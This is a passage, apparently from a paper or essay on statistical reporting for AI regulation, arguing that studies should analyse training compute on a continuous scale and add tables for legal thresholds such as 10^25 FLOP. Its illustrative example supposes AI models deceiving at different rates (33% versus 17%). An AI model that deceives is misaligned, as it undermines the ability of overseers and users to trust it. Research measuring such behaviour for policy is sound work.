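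This is a good reason to report results at the legal cut-off, and for some decisions the simple gap between the two groups is the right number to use. A legislator choosing which models to inspect for deception can rely on the average deception rates in the example, 33% for models above 10^25 FLOP and 17% for the others, without knowing why they differ. The reason for the difference matters if the legislator also wants to know whether the threshold will still work in two years. If newer models keep deceiving less, a threshold that selects the right models in 2026 may mostly select harmless ones by 2028.

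A paper can serve both research and regulation by making its main result an analysis of the underlying quantity, such as training compute, on a continuous scale, and adding a table for the thresholds in force. For each threshold, the table would give the number of models above and below it, the share of each group with the property being studied, and the number of models too close to the threshold to classify. A legislator could then see how many dangerous models a threshold would miss, which can't be read from an average for "frontier models".
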